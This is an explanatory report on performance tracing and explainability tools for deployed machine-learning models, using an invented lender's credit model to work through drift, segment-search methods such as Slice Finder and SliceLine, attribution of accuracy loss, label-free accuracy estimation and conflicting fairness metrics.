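# Performance tracing and explainability tools for the ethical deployment of machine-learning models

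## What the tools do and what is claimed for them

Performance tracing and explainability tools are software that companies use to monitor machine-learning models that have begun to affect real decisions. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past cases instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, card companies use them to detect fraudulent payments, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will need more care. The tools log each prediction and compare it with what later happened. In performance tracing, engineers use this log to find the groups of cases in which the model does badly. Explainability tools score how much each input influenced a prediction, often with a family of methods called SHAP. Both kinds of tool were first used to help fix models. Some vendors have also sold them as a way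 to make models fair, accountable and transparent, but it is much less clear that they can do that.

### Deployed models and how they fail

A deployed model is a trained model whose outputs affect real decisions. Each of its inputs, such as a person's income, is called a feature. The outcome, which engineers also call the "label" or "ground truth", is what happened in a case, such as whether a borrower repaid. Before release, developers run the model on past cases left out of its training and count its errors.

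A good score on that test gives less assurance than it seems to. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for how people and circumstances vary in real use. They focus mainly on systems that generate text and images, but consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning too.

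After a model is released, patterns that held in its training data may stop holding, for example because a recession begins or an advertising campaign brings in different kinds of customers. Engineers call this drift, whether the change is in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The systems around the model may also break, as when a nightly job fails and a column of data arrives empty. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, observe that both problems appear as a shift in the statistics of the data, and that neither the source nor the size of a shift determines whether anyone needs to act. Some shifts are only seasonal, such as those at Christmas.

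Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, but a model that receives bad data usually keeps returning scores that look like any others. In March 2022, for example, a coding error at Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting companies, led to inaccurate credit scores for hundreds of thousands of consumers, according to the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group (NCLC, 2025). The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that Equifax had supplied the wrong scores to lenders and others after someone put "test code" on a live server that ran a scoring model. The regulator fined Equifax $15 million for this and for its poor handling of consumer disputes. Testing the scoring model more thoroughly before release would not have caught the fault, which was introduced later and from outside the model.

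### A lender's model

From here on, this report uses an invented lender as its example. The lender's model flags borrowers who are likely to default (stop repaying), using four features: income, existing debt, postcode and length of credit history. The lender gives flagged borrowers a lower credit limit rather than refusing them credit.

Because the lender gives the people it flags a lower limit instead of refusing them, it eventually learns whether each of them repays. If it refused them all, it would never learn which of them would have repaid, so it could not count its mistakes among them. Practitioners in three of the seven group discussions that Leest and colleagues held described this difficulty, in which a system's own interventions hide the outcomes a team needs to check it. The example also assumes that the lower limit does not change who defaults, which a real lender could not take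 for granted.

Suppose the lender scores 1,000 borrowers and waits until all the outcomes are known.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. The model was right about the 60 flagged borrowers who defaulted and the 810 unflagged ones who repaid, so its accuracy is 870 out of 1,000, or 87%. The false positive rate is the share of repaying borrowers whom the model flagged, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulting borrowers whom it did not flag, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

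Accuracy alone can be very misleading. A model that flagged nobody would be useless, but it would be 90% accurate because it would be right about all 900 people who repaid. It is also easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged borrowers who went on to repay. The false positive rate is 90 out of the 900 borrowers who repaid, or 10%, while the share of flagged borrowers who repaid is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

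A false positive lowers a reliable borrower's credit limit, while a false negative costs the lender money. A lender that watches only its own losses therefore has a strong reason to track the false negative rate and less reason to track the false positive rate.

None of the four features is race or sex, which are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination. But a model can treat groups differently without using a protected attribute as an input, because another feature, called a proxy, may be correlated with it. Postcode is the standard example, since people of different races and incomes often live in different places. Esri, which makes mapping software, warns in its documentation that credit scoring by zip code may penalise people in low-income areas whatever their own credit histories. It mentions redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole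 neighbourhoods, as one way the pattern gets into training data. Length of credit history is a less obvious example, since young people and recent immigrants have had little time to build one.

### From alert to diagnosis

Monitoring usually means computing chosen measures at intervals and sending an alert when one crosses a threshold. Observability means having the records and analysis tools needed to find out why it did. Usage is not settled, and Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in use. They also say the field's shared terminology and tested methods are at an early stage.

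*Introducing ML Performance Tracing* uses an example to show why the distinction matters in practice. Its author, Aparna Dhinakaran, co-founded Arize AI, a company that sells such tools. In the example, an engineer receives an alert that a fraud model's performance has declined. The engineer learns of the problem before customers do, rather than later from a product manager, but still doesn't know what to fix.

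The lender could be in the same position. If its false negative rate rose from 40% to 55%, the alert would be the same for any of three causes. A supplier may have changed the format of the postcode file, in which case someone should repair the file. A new advertisement may have drawn in borrowers with short credit histories, of whom the training data held few examples, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a large local employer may have closed, which no feature of the model could have registered.

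Another difficulty is that loans take months or years to go bad. Leest and colleagues note that teams often lack timely outcomes, so they can see the inputs drifting but cannot yet tell whether the drift has done any harm. The lender can therefore learn little from an early alert about inputs, and must wait for the more informative alerts about error rates.

Engineers borrowed the notion of observability from conventional software, where it relies on event logs, summary metrics and traces. Arize AI's *Key Components of Observability* gives each a counterpart in machine learning: a store of individual predictions, metrics computed from them, and performance tracing. In conventional software, a trace follows one request through the parts of a system. Arize extends the term to mean a comparison of a model's performance across datasets and across slices, which are subsets of cases that share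 certain values, such as borrowers with a short credit history. (Other vendors call slices segments or cohorts.) The older meaning has since returned with applications built on language models, where an application trace is a record of the steps taken on one request.

In seven sessions, Leest and colleagues talked about model monitoring with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams in six sessions recorded summary measures of their model's predictions, and teams in four recorded measures of outcomes. Definitions for splitting the data into subgroups, such as by device type or heavy use, also came up in four. The researchers rated only one team's monitoring as advanced. The sample is small and was recruited partly through the researchers' own network, so these proportions are weak evidence about companies in general.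 However, a survey they cite also found that 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or home-made ones, which suggests that a company with a commercial tracing product is already better equipped than most.

### The claim that the tools make models ethical

WhyLabs, a Seattle startup whose platform monitored data and models, concisely made the ethical case for these tools in *Achieving Ethical AI with Model Performance Tracing and ML Explainability*, a product announcement of 2 February 2023. The company named fairness, accountability and transparency as the three goals of ethical AI and presented its new functions as ways to reach them. It also made a commercial case, reminding customers that neglecting ethics had led to public scandals, abandoned projects and lawsuits.

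Customers could segment their data by the model's features or by additional attributes, and compute metrics for each segment. A tracing dashboard compared the performance and size of one segment with those of another segment or the whole dataset, over any period. An explainability dashboard ranked the features that had contributed most to the model's predictions, so customers could check whether those features were relevant. WhyLabs gave the example of a mortgage-eligibility model, whose predictions should not depend on the applicant's gender. Monitors raised alerts when something looked wrong, and serious alerts could go to product managers and other stakeholders as well as engineers.

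WhyLabs did not define its three goals, so their meaning has to come from the functions it attached to them. Fairness seems to mean that the model has no troubling differences in performance between groups and no features that bring in bias. Accountability seems to mean keeping the responsible team informed of worrying behaviour. WhyLabs did not tie transparency to any one function, but it is best read as the ability of people inside the company, technical or not, to see what drives the predictions. These senses of accountability and transparency are narrow. A borrower whose limit the lender had cut might expect accountability to include a way to complain and transparency to include being told the reason, but WhyLabs described no function for either.

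The announcement ended with four questions that a customer who monitored a model with WhyLabs would be able to answer. In paraphrase:

1. Does the model treat different groups of users fairly?
2. Do its error rates differ from group to group?
3. Does it base predictions on features that could bring in bias?
4. Is the customer watching for drift, so that the software stays fair over time?

These questions are not equally hard to answer. A lender can find out whether error rates differ between groups by counting, if it knows which group each borrower belongs to and how each loan ended. To judge whether the model is fair, someone must first decide which differences would be unfair. The question about drift is about what the customer itself does, so a customer can truthfully answer yes as soon as it switches the monitor on.

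### The vendors since 2022

Arize had made a similar offer the year before, announcing performance tracing on 29 March 2022 and a product called Bias Tracing on 27 April, according to its blog. In *Arize AI Launches Bias Tracing, a Tool for Uprooting Algorithmic Bias*, Tammy Le argued that removing race from a model's features is not enough, because historical bias remains in the rest of the data, and that existing fairness dashboards left teams unable to find out why a disparity arose. Le gave the example of a fraud model whose false positive rate was 7.6 times as high for customers in lower-income zip codes as for those in median-income ones. Breaking the rate down by type of merchant showed that the gap was among the widest for bail bonds and construction services. VentureBeat placed Arize among a small group of companies adapting conventional software tracing to AI.

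Arize was the more guarded of the two vendors about explainability. Its observability guide recommends using feature scores to decide where to look first. It also warns that explainability "should not be used as a silver bullet", though this warning is about troubleshooting rather than ethics.

WhyLabs came out of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and investors valued it at $37 million in 2021. On 23 January 2025 it released its platform as open-source software, and its website announced that the company was discontinuing operations. GeekWire reported that Apple had acquired it and that its founders now worked there. The European Commission's entry for the deal, dated 24 January, describes it more narrowly, as a right to make job offers to certain WhyLabs employees in the Americas and a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting,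 WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025) also describes it as a deal to hire employees.

When WhyLabs closed, its customers risked losing the evidence of how they had checked their models. A lender that wants to show this to an auditor needs assurance records: dated error rates for each group, the alerts that fired, what staff did about them, and which version of the model was running at the time. WhyLabs kept its hosted service open to existing customers until 9 March 2025, about six weeks after it released the code. Its notice said that only enterprise customers with an active subscription could export their data. Anyone could now run the software on their own machines, but this would not restore a customer's past records. They would also get no fixes from WhyLabs and would need a separate licence for the library that draws some of the charts.

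The WhyLabs service worked from statistics that it computed on the customer's side, and the company advertised that it never moved or copied the raw data, so what a customer could rebuild depended on what it had kept. A lender that had stored its own predictions, outcomes and group labels could recompute every error rate, but one that had relied on the dashboard would have lost those figures unless it had exported them in time. Records of who received an alert, and when, would be even harder to reconstruct. The export terms in the contract therefore matter, as does regularly saving the underlying data in a form that does not need the supplier's software.

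By then the industry was turning to language models, which produce text, and to agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software. WhyLabs' last home page led with security for such systems, although it still offered to trace which cohorts introduce bias. The market consolidated in 2026. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) reported that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January and that Cisco bought Galileo in April. Langfuse and Galileo both make tools for applications built on language models. In August Dynatrace, which sells observability tools for conventional software, agreed to pay $915 million for Arize (Dynatrace, 2026). It had completed the purchase by 2 October, according to *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026).

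In its statement on the sale, Arize AI (2026) said it was "built as an agent-first platform", which fits what it sells now but is hard to reconcile with its 2022 posts about fraud scores and delivery times. Its home page in September 2026, *Agent Observability, Evaluation & Improvement Platform*, lists three questions for customers about what their agent did, whether it is getting better or worse, and whether a proposed fix will help. None of these questions is about groups of people. Arize AI still offers bias tracing, and in *Bias Tracing (Fairness)* it instructs users to open a fairness tab, choose a sensitive group and a base group, and compare the two.

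## How performance tracing finds where a model is failing

To trace a fall in performance, engineers split the model's current and earlier results by segment, compare them, and look for a cause in the segments where performance fell most. A lender could do much of this in a spreadsheet. It gets harder when there are too many possible segments to check, or when the outcomes will not arrive for a year.

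### What the log keeps

Some tools keep every raw prediction record in what Arize's *The Next Evolutionary Step In Model Performance Management* calls an "inference store". For each borrower, the lender's store would hold an ID, the four features, the model's score and the decision. The ID lets the lender add the outcome months later. Because the store has all the features, the lender can also split the records in ways nobody had thought of when the model made its predictions.

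WhyLabs kept summaries instead. Its open-source library, whylogs, turns each batch of data into a profile, which WhyLabs' *Profile Overview* describes as a compact statistical summary. Profiles can be merged, so thirty daily profiles can be combined into a monthly one. For each column, WhyLabs stores counts of missing values, the minimum, maximum, median and variance, an approximate number of distinct values, the most frequent items, and a histogram for numeric columns. According to whylogs' *Profiling*, building a profile takes a single pass over the data and captures rare events that a random sample could miss.

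A profile uses few resources, but it describes each column separately. From an ordinary profile of 1,000 borrowers, the lender might learn that 200 had short credit histories and that the model flagged 150, but not how many of the 200 it flagged. To get figures for a segment, the lender has to specify the segment in advance. In the sample code in WhyLabs' *Performance Tracing*, the engineer names the segment column when logging the data. If the lender segmented its March data only by postcode, it cannot find out in June how short-history borrowers fared in March unless it kept the raw records and can profile them again. The sample code also reads the prediction and the outcome from one table, so the lender has to match them first.

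### Matching outcomes and choosing a comparison

How soon the lender can match predictions to outcomes depends on what the model predicts. A ride-hailing company learns within minutes whether its estimated arrival time was right, while a lender may wait years. For long delays, Arize suggests watching something that arrives sooner and is correlated with the outcome, such as the share of credit card customers who pay late. Many late payers catch up, however, so a rise in late payments is a warning and not a count of the model's mistakes. (Some outcomes never arrive at all, such as those of applicants whom a lender refuses, and the next section deals with them.)

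Delay can also distort a comparison between periods. By June, loans made in January have had longer to default than loans made in April. If the lender counts every loan that has not yet defaulted as repaid, the April loans will seem to contain fewer defaults than they really do. To compare the two groups fairly, the lender has to measure both at the same age, for example six months after each loan began.

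Arize's rule for comparisons is to change either the model or the data and hold the other constant. An engineer can run one model on several datasets, or several models on one dataset. Arize's *How to Troubleshoot Performance Monitors* suggests comparing against training data, validation data (past cases kept out of training), another period of use, or another version of the model. Training data makes the model look better than it is, since the model has already learned from those cases. Validation data is fairer but may be old. After an alert, the most useful comparison is usually the last period in which the model was working normally, because the problem comes from something that has changed since then.

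Arize also suggests a rolling baseline, such as performance over the last 30 days. This suits detecting sudden failures. But if accuracy falls by half a point a month, the baseline falls with it, and the model can lose six points in a year without setting off an alert.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Suppose the lender compares this month with last month and splits its borrowers by length of credit history.

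| | Share last month | Accuracy last month | Share this month | Accuracy this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 80% | 92% | 70% | 92% |
| Short history | 20% | 85% | 30% | 75% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 90.6% | 100% | 86.9% |

Overall accuracy fell by 3.7 points for two reasons. Short-history borrowers, whom the model has always predicted less accurately, now make up a larger share of the total, and the model has become worse at predicting them. To separate the two effects, the lender can calculate what accuracy would have been if only the mix had changed. This month's shares and last month's accuracies give 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 85 = 89.9%, so the change in mix accounts for 0.7 points of the fall. The other 3.0 points come from the 10-point drop in accuracy among short-history borrowers, who are now 30% of the total.

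For any number of segments, the formula is:

change in overall accuracy = sum of [(new share − old share) × old accuracy] + sum of [new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)]

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changes within segments. The same formula works for the false negative rate if each segment's share is its share of the borrowers who defaulted.

The split is useful because the two parts call for different responses. If the whole fall had come from the mix of borrowers, the model would still perform as well as before on each kind of borrower, and the lender might only review its advertising. A drop of 10 points within one segment means something about those borrowers, or the data on them, has changed.

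However, the split depends on the order of the calculation, which changed the mix first in the example above. If the lender changes the accuracies first, it attributes 2.0 points to worse accuracy and 1.7 to the mix, because the extra short-history borrowers are then counted at their segment's new accuracy of 75%. The split also depends on how the lender defines the segments. Worse accuracy among short-history borrowers could come from a change of mix within that group, for instance if more of them now have large debts.

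### From a segment to a cause

With dozens of segments, the lender needs a way to rank them. The WhyLabs dashboard highlighted segments whose accuracy fell below a reference line, which by default was the model's overall accuracy. WhyLabs' *Segment Analysis*, which documents a later version, describes the same display with a preset for investigating bias. Unless every segment performs identically, at least one will be below the overall accuracy, so a highlighted segment is not in itself evidence of a fault.

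Arize ranks segments by a "performance impact score", which is the gap between the segment's performance and the overall figure, multiplied by the segment's share of cases. This month, short-history borrowers are 11.9 points below the overall accuracy and make up 30% of cases, so their score is about 3.6. A segment 20 points below the average with only 1% of the cases would score 0.2. (A step-by-step version in the same guide tells engineers to divide by the share. This must be a slip, because the tiny segment would then score 2,000 and the short-history borrowers about 40.)

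The score compares a segment with the current average and does not account for the segment's own past. Short-history borrowers would have had the highest score last month too, at 1.1, when nothing was wrong. A lender trying to explain a sudden fall in performance should therefore look for the segments whose scores have risen most.

Arize also lets users exclude a segment and see the metric recalculated, which it calls a counterfactual analysis. Without short-history borrowers, the lender's model would be 92% accurate. That is its accuracy for everyone else, so the lender can't use it to predict what a repair would achieve. If the lender restored accuracy on short-history borrowers to 85%, overall accuracy would reach only 89.9%.

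A lender that has found the right segment may still not know why the model is failing there. Arize lists three common causes. A feature may contain bad data, as when every pickup location in a ride-hailing app is half a mile off, and data engineers must find where the error arises. A feature may have drifted, as when a fraud model receives many transactions from a merchant that is new to it, and retraining may help. Or the labels may be faulty, as in Arize's example of a house-price model whose training data gave one zip code two different city names, one of which was associated with higher prices.

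The lender's table fits more than one of these. Suppose the supplier of credit histories switched from months to years, so that a borrower with ten years of history now seems to have ten months. Many long-history borrowers would move into the short-history segment with false inputs, so the segment would grow and its accuracy would fall. Much the same would happen if an advertisement had attracted people who were new to credit. The lender would have to look at individual records to tell the two causes apart, which is another reason to keep those records.

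Arize's three causes also leave out the employer that closes, since every feature value is then correct and none need have drifted.

### Searching for segments automatically

So far the lender has known which segment to look at. Suppose it divides each of its four features into ten bands. A segment can be limited to one band of a feature or include all ten, which makes 11 × 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 14,640 possible segments, leaving out the one that includes every band of every feature. With twenty such features, there would be more than 600 billion billion.

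Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder to search for segments of the data where a model performs poorly. It starts with segments defined by one condition, such as a short credit history, and compares the model's average loss inside and outside each segment. Loss is a penalty that grows the more confidently the model is wrong. Slice Finder divides the gap by the spread of the individual losses to get an effect size. If the effect size passes a threshold set by the user, and a statistical test shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, it reports the segment and does not divide it further. It then adds a second condition to the segments that did not qualify, then a third, until it has found as many segments as the user asked for. The results tend to be large segments that a person can describe in a few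 words.

Chung and colleagues tried this on US census records, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The largest problem segment was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records. Husbands and wives came next as separate segments. The three segments contain mostly the same people, so they probably reflect one weakness. *HiBug2* (2025) has similar evidence from images, where repairing a model on one segment also improved its performance on overlapping segments.

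The researchers also planted faults by choosing segments at random and flipping half of the labels in them, because nobody knew all of the census model's real faults. Slice Finder's search recovered the planted segments more accurately than a version based on a decision tree, which can only find segments that do not overlap. Both did far better than clustering similar records.

Because Slice Finder stops dividing a segment once it qualifies, it can miss a much worse one inside it. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raised this objection and designed a search that is guaranteed to find the segments with the highest scores. Their score weighs how bad a segment is against how small it is:

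score = a × (segment's error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − a) × (number of all cases ÷ number in segment − 1)

The user chooses the weight *a*, up to 1, and only segments with a positive score qualify. The choice of *a* can change which segments qualify. The lender's short-history borrowers make up 30% of cases and have an error rate of 25%, against 13.1% overall. With *a* at 0.95, the value in most of the paper's experiments, they score about 0.75, so SliceLine could report them. With *a* at 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, they score about −0.71, so it would not.

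SliceLine can be exact because adding a condition never makes a segment larger or increases its total error. The program uses this to calculate the highest score that any subdivision of a segment could reach, and skips them all if that score is too low. Searching combinations of up to three conditions in a census dataset took 5.6 seconds. On 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, a cluster of computers searched up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. The results are exact only up to the number of conditions searched, and on three datasets with many correlated or large segments, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four. By default, SliceLine also ignores segments with fewer than 1% of the cases, so it would not show a lender with 100,000 borrowers a group of 900, however badly the model did on them.

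Images, unlike tables, have no columns to split by. A model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and so miss untreated patients, but the hospital's data may not record who has a drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using a model trained on both images and text to turn each image into a list of numbers. It groups images that have similar numbers and on which the classifier makes similar errors, then looks for a phrase that describes each group. In tests on 1,235 settings with a known weak segment, Domino found the segment in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) presents a method that outperformed Domino on a related benchmark of 886 settings.

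These tests measure whether the software groups the right images, but an engineer still has to work out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this. Each student saw sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of image on which an object detector seemed to fail. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. When students saw a random selection of the detector's errors, 35% of descriptions were correct. This rose to 49% when an algorithm called PlaneSpot chose the photographs and 73% when Domino did, though only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

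The study had only fifteen students, but a larger one would be unlikely to remove another problem, which is that a description could fit most of the photographs in a set and still be wrong. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms select for errors. If the software picks out the snowy photographs that the detector got wrong, an engineer will conclude that it fails in snow, even if it does well on most snowy photographs. The three students who saw each set also all gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets. An engineer should therefore treat such a segment as a hypothesis and test it on fresh cases that fit the description.

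### False alarms

Searching many segments also produces false alarms by chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 87% in every segment. In a segment of 50 borrowers, chance alone will push measured accuracy below 78% about one time in forty. A search through 1,000 such segments would therefore turn up about 25 that seem to have a serious problem, and ranking the segments from least to most accurate would put these first.

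Significance tests don't fully solve the problem, because the risk of a false alarm grows with each test the tool runs. Chung and colleagues point out that if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% risk of at least one. Slice Finder handles this with a method called alpha-investing, which starts with a set amount of acceptable risk, uses some on each test, and regains some whenever a test finds a significant difference. This suits an interactive tool because nobody has to know in advance how many tests there will be.

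Sagadeeva and Boehm argued that SliceLine doesn't need such a correction because a minimum segment size, a short list of results and inspection by a person make false discoveries unlikely. But a short list of the worst results out of thousands is likely to include segments that scored badly by chance, and the Johnson study gives little reason to rely on inspection.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a stricter procedure on a language model's answers to two public benchmarks. They listed properties that might explain the errors, such as question length, and shuffled each property among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. Any property that passed this test also had to show a difference of at least 10 points in a second set of questions. SliceLine found groups with high error rates in both benchmarks, but none of the listed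 properties passed the stricter procedure.

This does not prove that SliceLine's groups were spurious. The benchmark samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations of that size the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be 36 points or more for the procedure to catch it in about 80% of simulations. The procedure also raised false alarms. When the researchers removed all real patterns from one benchmark's data, it still confirmed at least one difference in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for an older and simpler correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

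The lender has many more cases than this, enough to split them in two. It can search one half for segments where the model performs badly, then measure those segments again in the other half, which played no part in choosing them. Results for small segments will remain uncertain. If the lender has only 50 borrowers of some kind, it may have to wait for more before it can tell whether the model performs badly for them.

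### Dividing a fall among several changes

Segments show where accuracy fell, but several things may have changed at once. The lender's borrowers may be younger than before, carry more debt for their age, and default more often at a given level of debt. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each such change contributed to the fall.

The method begins with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. It treats each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, as a part that can change independently: the distribution of age, of debt given age, and of default given both. It estimates how the model would perform under every possible combination of changed and unchanged parts. It then averages the effect of each change over all the orders in which the changes could have happened. This average is the Shapley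 value, from game theory. A later section works through the arithmetic, which SHAP also uses.

In the lender's table, the change in mix accounts for 0.7 points of the fall if it is applied first and 1.7 if it is applied last. Averaging the two attributes 1.2 points to the mix and leaves 2.5 for worse accuracy within segments. The parts still add up to the 3.7-point fall, and the result no longer depends on which change is applied first.

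Zhang and colleagues reweight the old cases to simulate a dataset in which only the age of borrowers has changed, since no such dataset exists. In the lender's example, each short-history borrower from last month would count 1.5 times, because their share rose from 20% to 30%, and each long-history borrower 0.875 times. The weighted accuracy is 89.9%, the same as before. For more complicated data, the researchers train classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from the classifiers' predictions.

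Zhang and colleagues checked the method on three datasets in which they knew the true changes, then applied it to patients in intensive care. They trained a model to predict deaths in four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it in four hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should explain part of any drop in performance. The model's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions together, or on the South alone, where they had limited themselves to 250 patients.

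In a second study, of tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to differences in the images rather than in how they related to the diagnosis. The true cause of the loss was unknown, but this result agreed with earlier work on the same images.

The method needs a good deal of causal knowledge. It assumes that the graph is correct, that the data includes every variable in it, and that the parts can change independently. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method needs the graph to attribute a loss of accuracy correctly, because the same loss could come from a change in X if X causes Y, or from a change in Y if Y causes X. The data generally cannot show which variable causes the other. A lender, for example, would have to decide whether debt leads to default or whether people already in financial trouble borrow more. The method would also have trouble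 with the closed employer, which is not among its variables.

Reweighting is limited when the lender starts lending in a new town, because there are no old cases from there to give extra weight to. The researchers found that their estimated weights varied somewhat, and they call the work a proof of concept. Still, the method estimates how much each change helped or harmed the model, which a drift monitor cannot do.

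### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

All of these methods need outcomes. While the lender waits for those outcomes, it can estimate the model's accuracy from the model's confidence, provided the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives each borrower in a large group a 20% chance of default, about 20% of them default.

Take three new borrowers, and suppose for simplicity that the model flags anyone whose chance of default is above 50%.

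| Estimated chance of default | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Will repay | 90% |
| 30% | Will repay | 70% |
| 80% | Will default | 80% |

The expected accuracy is the average of the last column, (90 + 70 + 80) ÷ 3 = 80%. Calculating it doesn't require waiting to see who defaults. Three borrowers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation over thousands could be close to the model's actual accuracy.

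*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two of the methods that build on this idea. Difference of Confidence estimates the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence between the validation data and the new data. If average confidence falls from 88% to 84%, it estimates that accuracy has fallen by 4 points. Because it uses only the change, the model's average confidence does not have to match its accuracy on the validation data. The other method, ATC, sets a confidence threshold and counts every prediction above it as right and every one below it as wrong.

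Now suppose the large employer closes. The first two borrowers' true chances of default rise to 40% and 60%, while the third's stays at 80%. The three predictions now have chances of 60%, 40% and 80% of being right, so expected accuracy is 60%. But the borrowers' incomes, debts, postcodes and credit histories have not yet changed, so the model gives them the same scores, and estimated accuracy stays at 80%. No method that uses only the inputs and the model's scores could detect the difference.

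The estimate can also be wrong when the inputs change but their relation to outcomes stays the same (covariate shift). *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one population often give unreliable confidence on another. For example, among predictions made with 80% confidence, a model might be right about 85% of borrowers with long histories and 65% of those with short ones. If a quarter of the borrowers have short histories, the average is 80% and the model seems calibrated. If half do, the model is right only 75% of the time, even though its accuracy for each group is the same. Calibrating the model separately for each group would fix this example, but only if the lender thought to divide borrowers by length of history.

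Other methods relax some assumptions but add others. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method that allows both the outcomes and the inputs to shift, but only if few of the inputs do. Because the estimates depend on such assumptions, a lender should record its estimated accuracy separately from its measured accuracy and compare the two whenever a batch of loans matures. If the estimates were too high, it should stop relying on them for the loans still running.

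## Comparing error rates between groups of people

Performance tracing works the same way whether the segments are types of merchant or groups of people. WhyLabs used both "performance tracing" and "bias tracing" as names for one dashboard, and a lender that knows its borrowers' sex can split its records by sex as easily as by length of credit history. An engineer looking for a fault can examine any segment that helps find the cause, and stop once the model's performance has recovered. To judge fairness, however, the lender has to examine particular groups even when nothing has changed, and decide which of the model's rates ought to be equal between them. It may also not know who belongs to which group, or whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans.

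Accuracy, which WhyLabs' dashboard showed first, is a poor measure to start with because it can be the same for groups with very different error rates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) includes an example in which this happens with groups that all have 50% accuracy. A lender's model could be equally accurate for men and women if it wrongly flagged reliable men about as often as it missed women who later defaulted.

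### Which rates should be equal

One standard, equal selection rates (also called demographic parity), requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever share of each goes on to default. The four-fifths rule of thumb is looser. Each group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) formalises this test. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines, which the employment regulator is preparing to withdraw, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

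Equal error rates require a model to wrongly flag the same share of reliable borrowers in each group and miss the same share of defaulters. Equal precision requires the share of flagged borrowers who default to be the same in every group, so that a flag indicates the same likelihood of default regardless of the borrower's group.

A model can meet one of these standards and badly fail another, even though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the lender has 3,000 borrowers in each of two groups, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B default.

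| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged, and defaulted | 210 | 420 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 140 | 280 |
| Share of group flagged | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 11.7% |

The model has equal precision in both groups and misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet it flags borrowers in group B twice as often, and a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to lose part of their credit limit. The model still passes the four-fifths rule, because the share of borrowers who keep their full limit in group B (76.7%) is 87% of the share in group A (88.3%), above the 80% minimum.

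### Why the standards conflict

A better programmer could not remove the conflict from this table, because the four rates are tied together. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that defaults. The model flags a share of those defaulters equal to 1 − false negative rate. At a precision of 60%, it also makes two wrong flags for every three right ones, or (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of borrowers who repay gives:

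false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 5.2% for group A and (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 11.7% for group B. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model's flags are never wrong. The lender could keep precision at 60% and bring group B's false positive rate down to 5.2%, but the model would then miss 69% of group B's defaulters.

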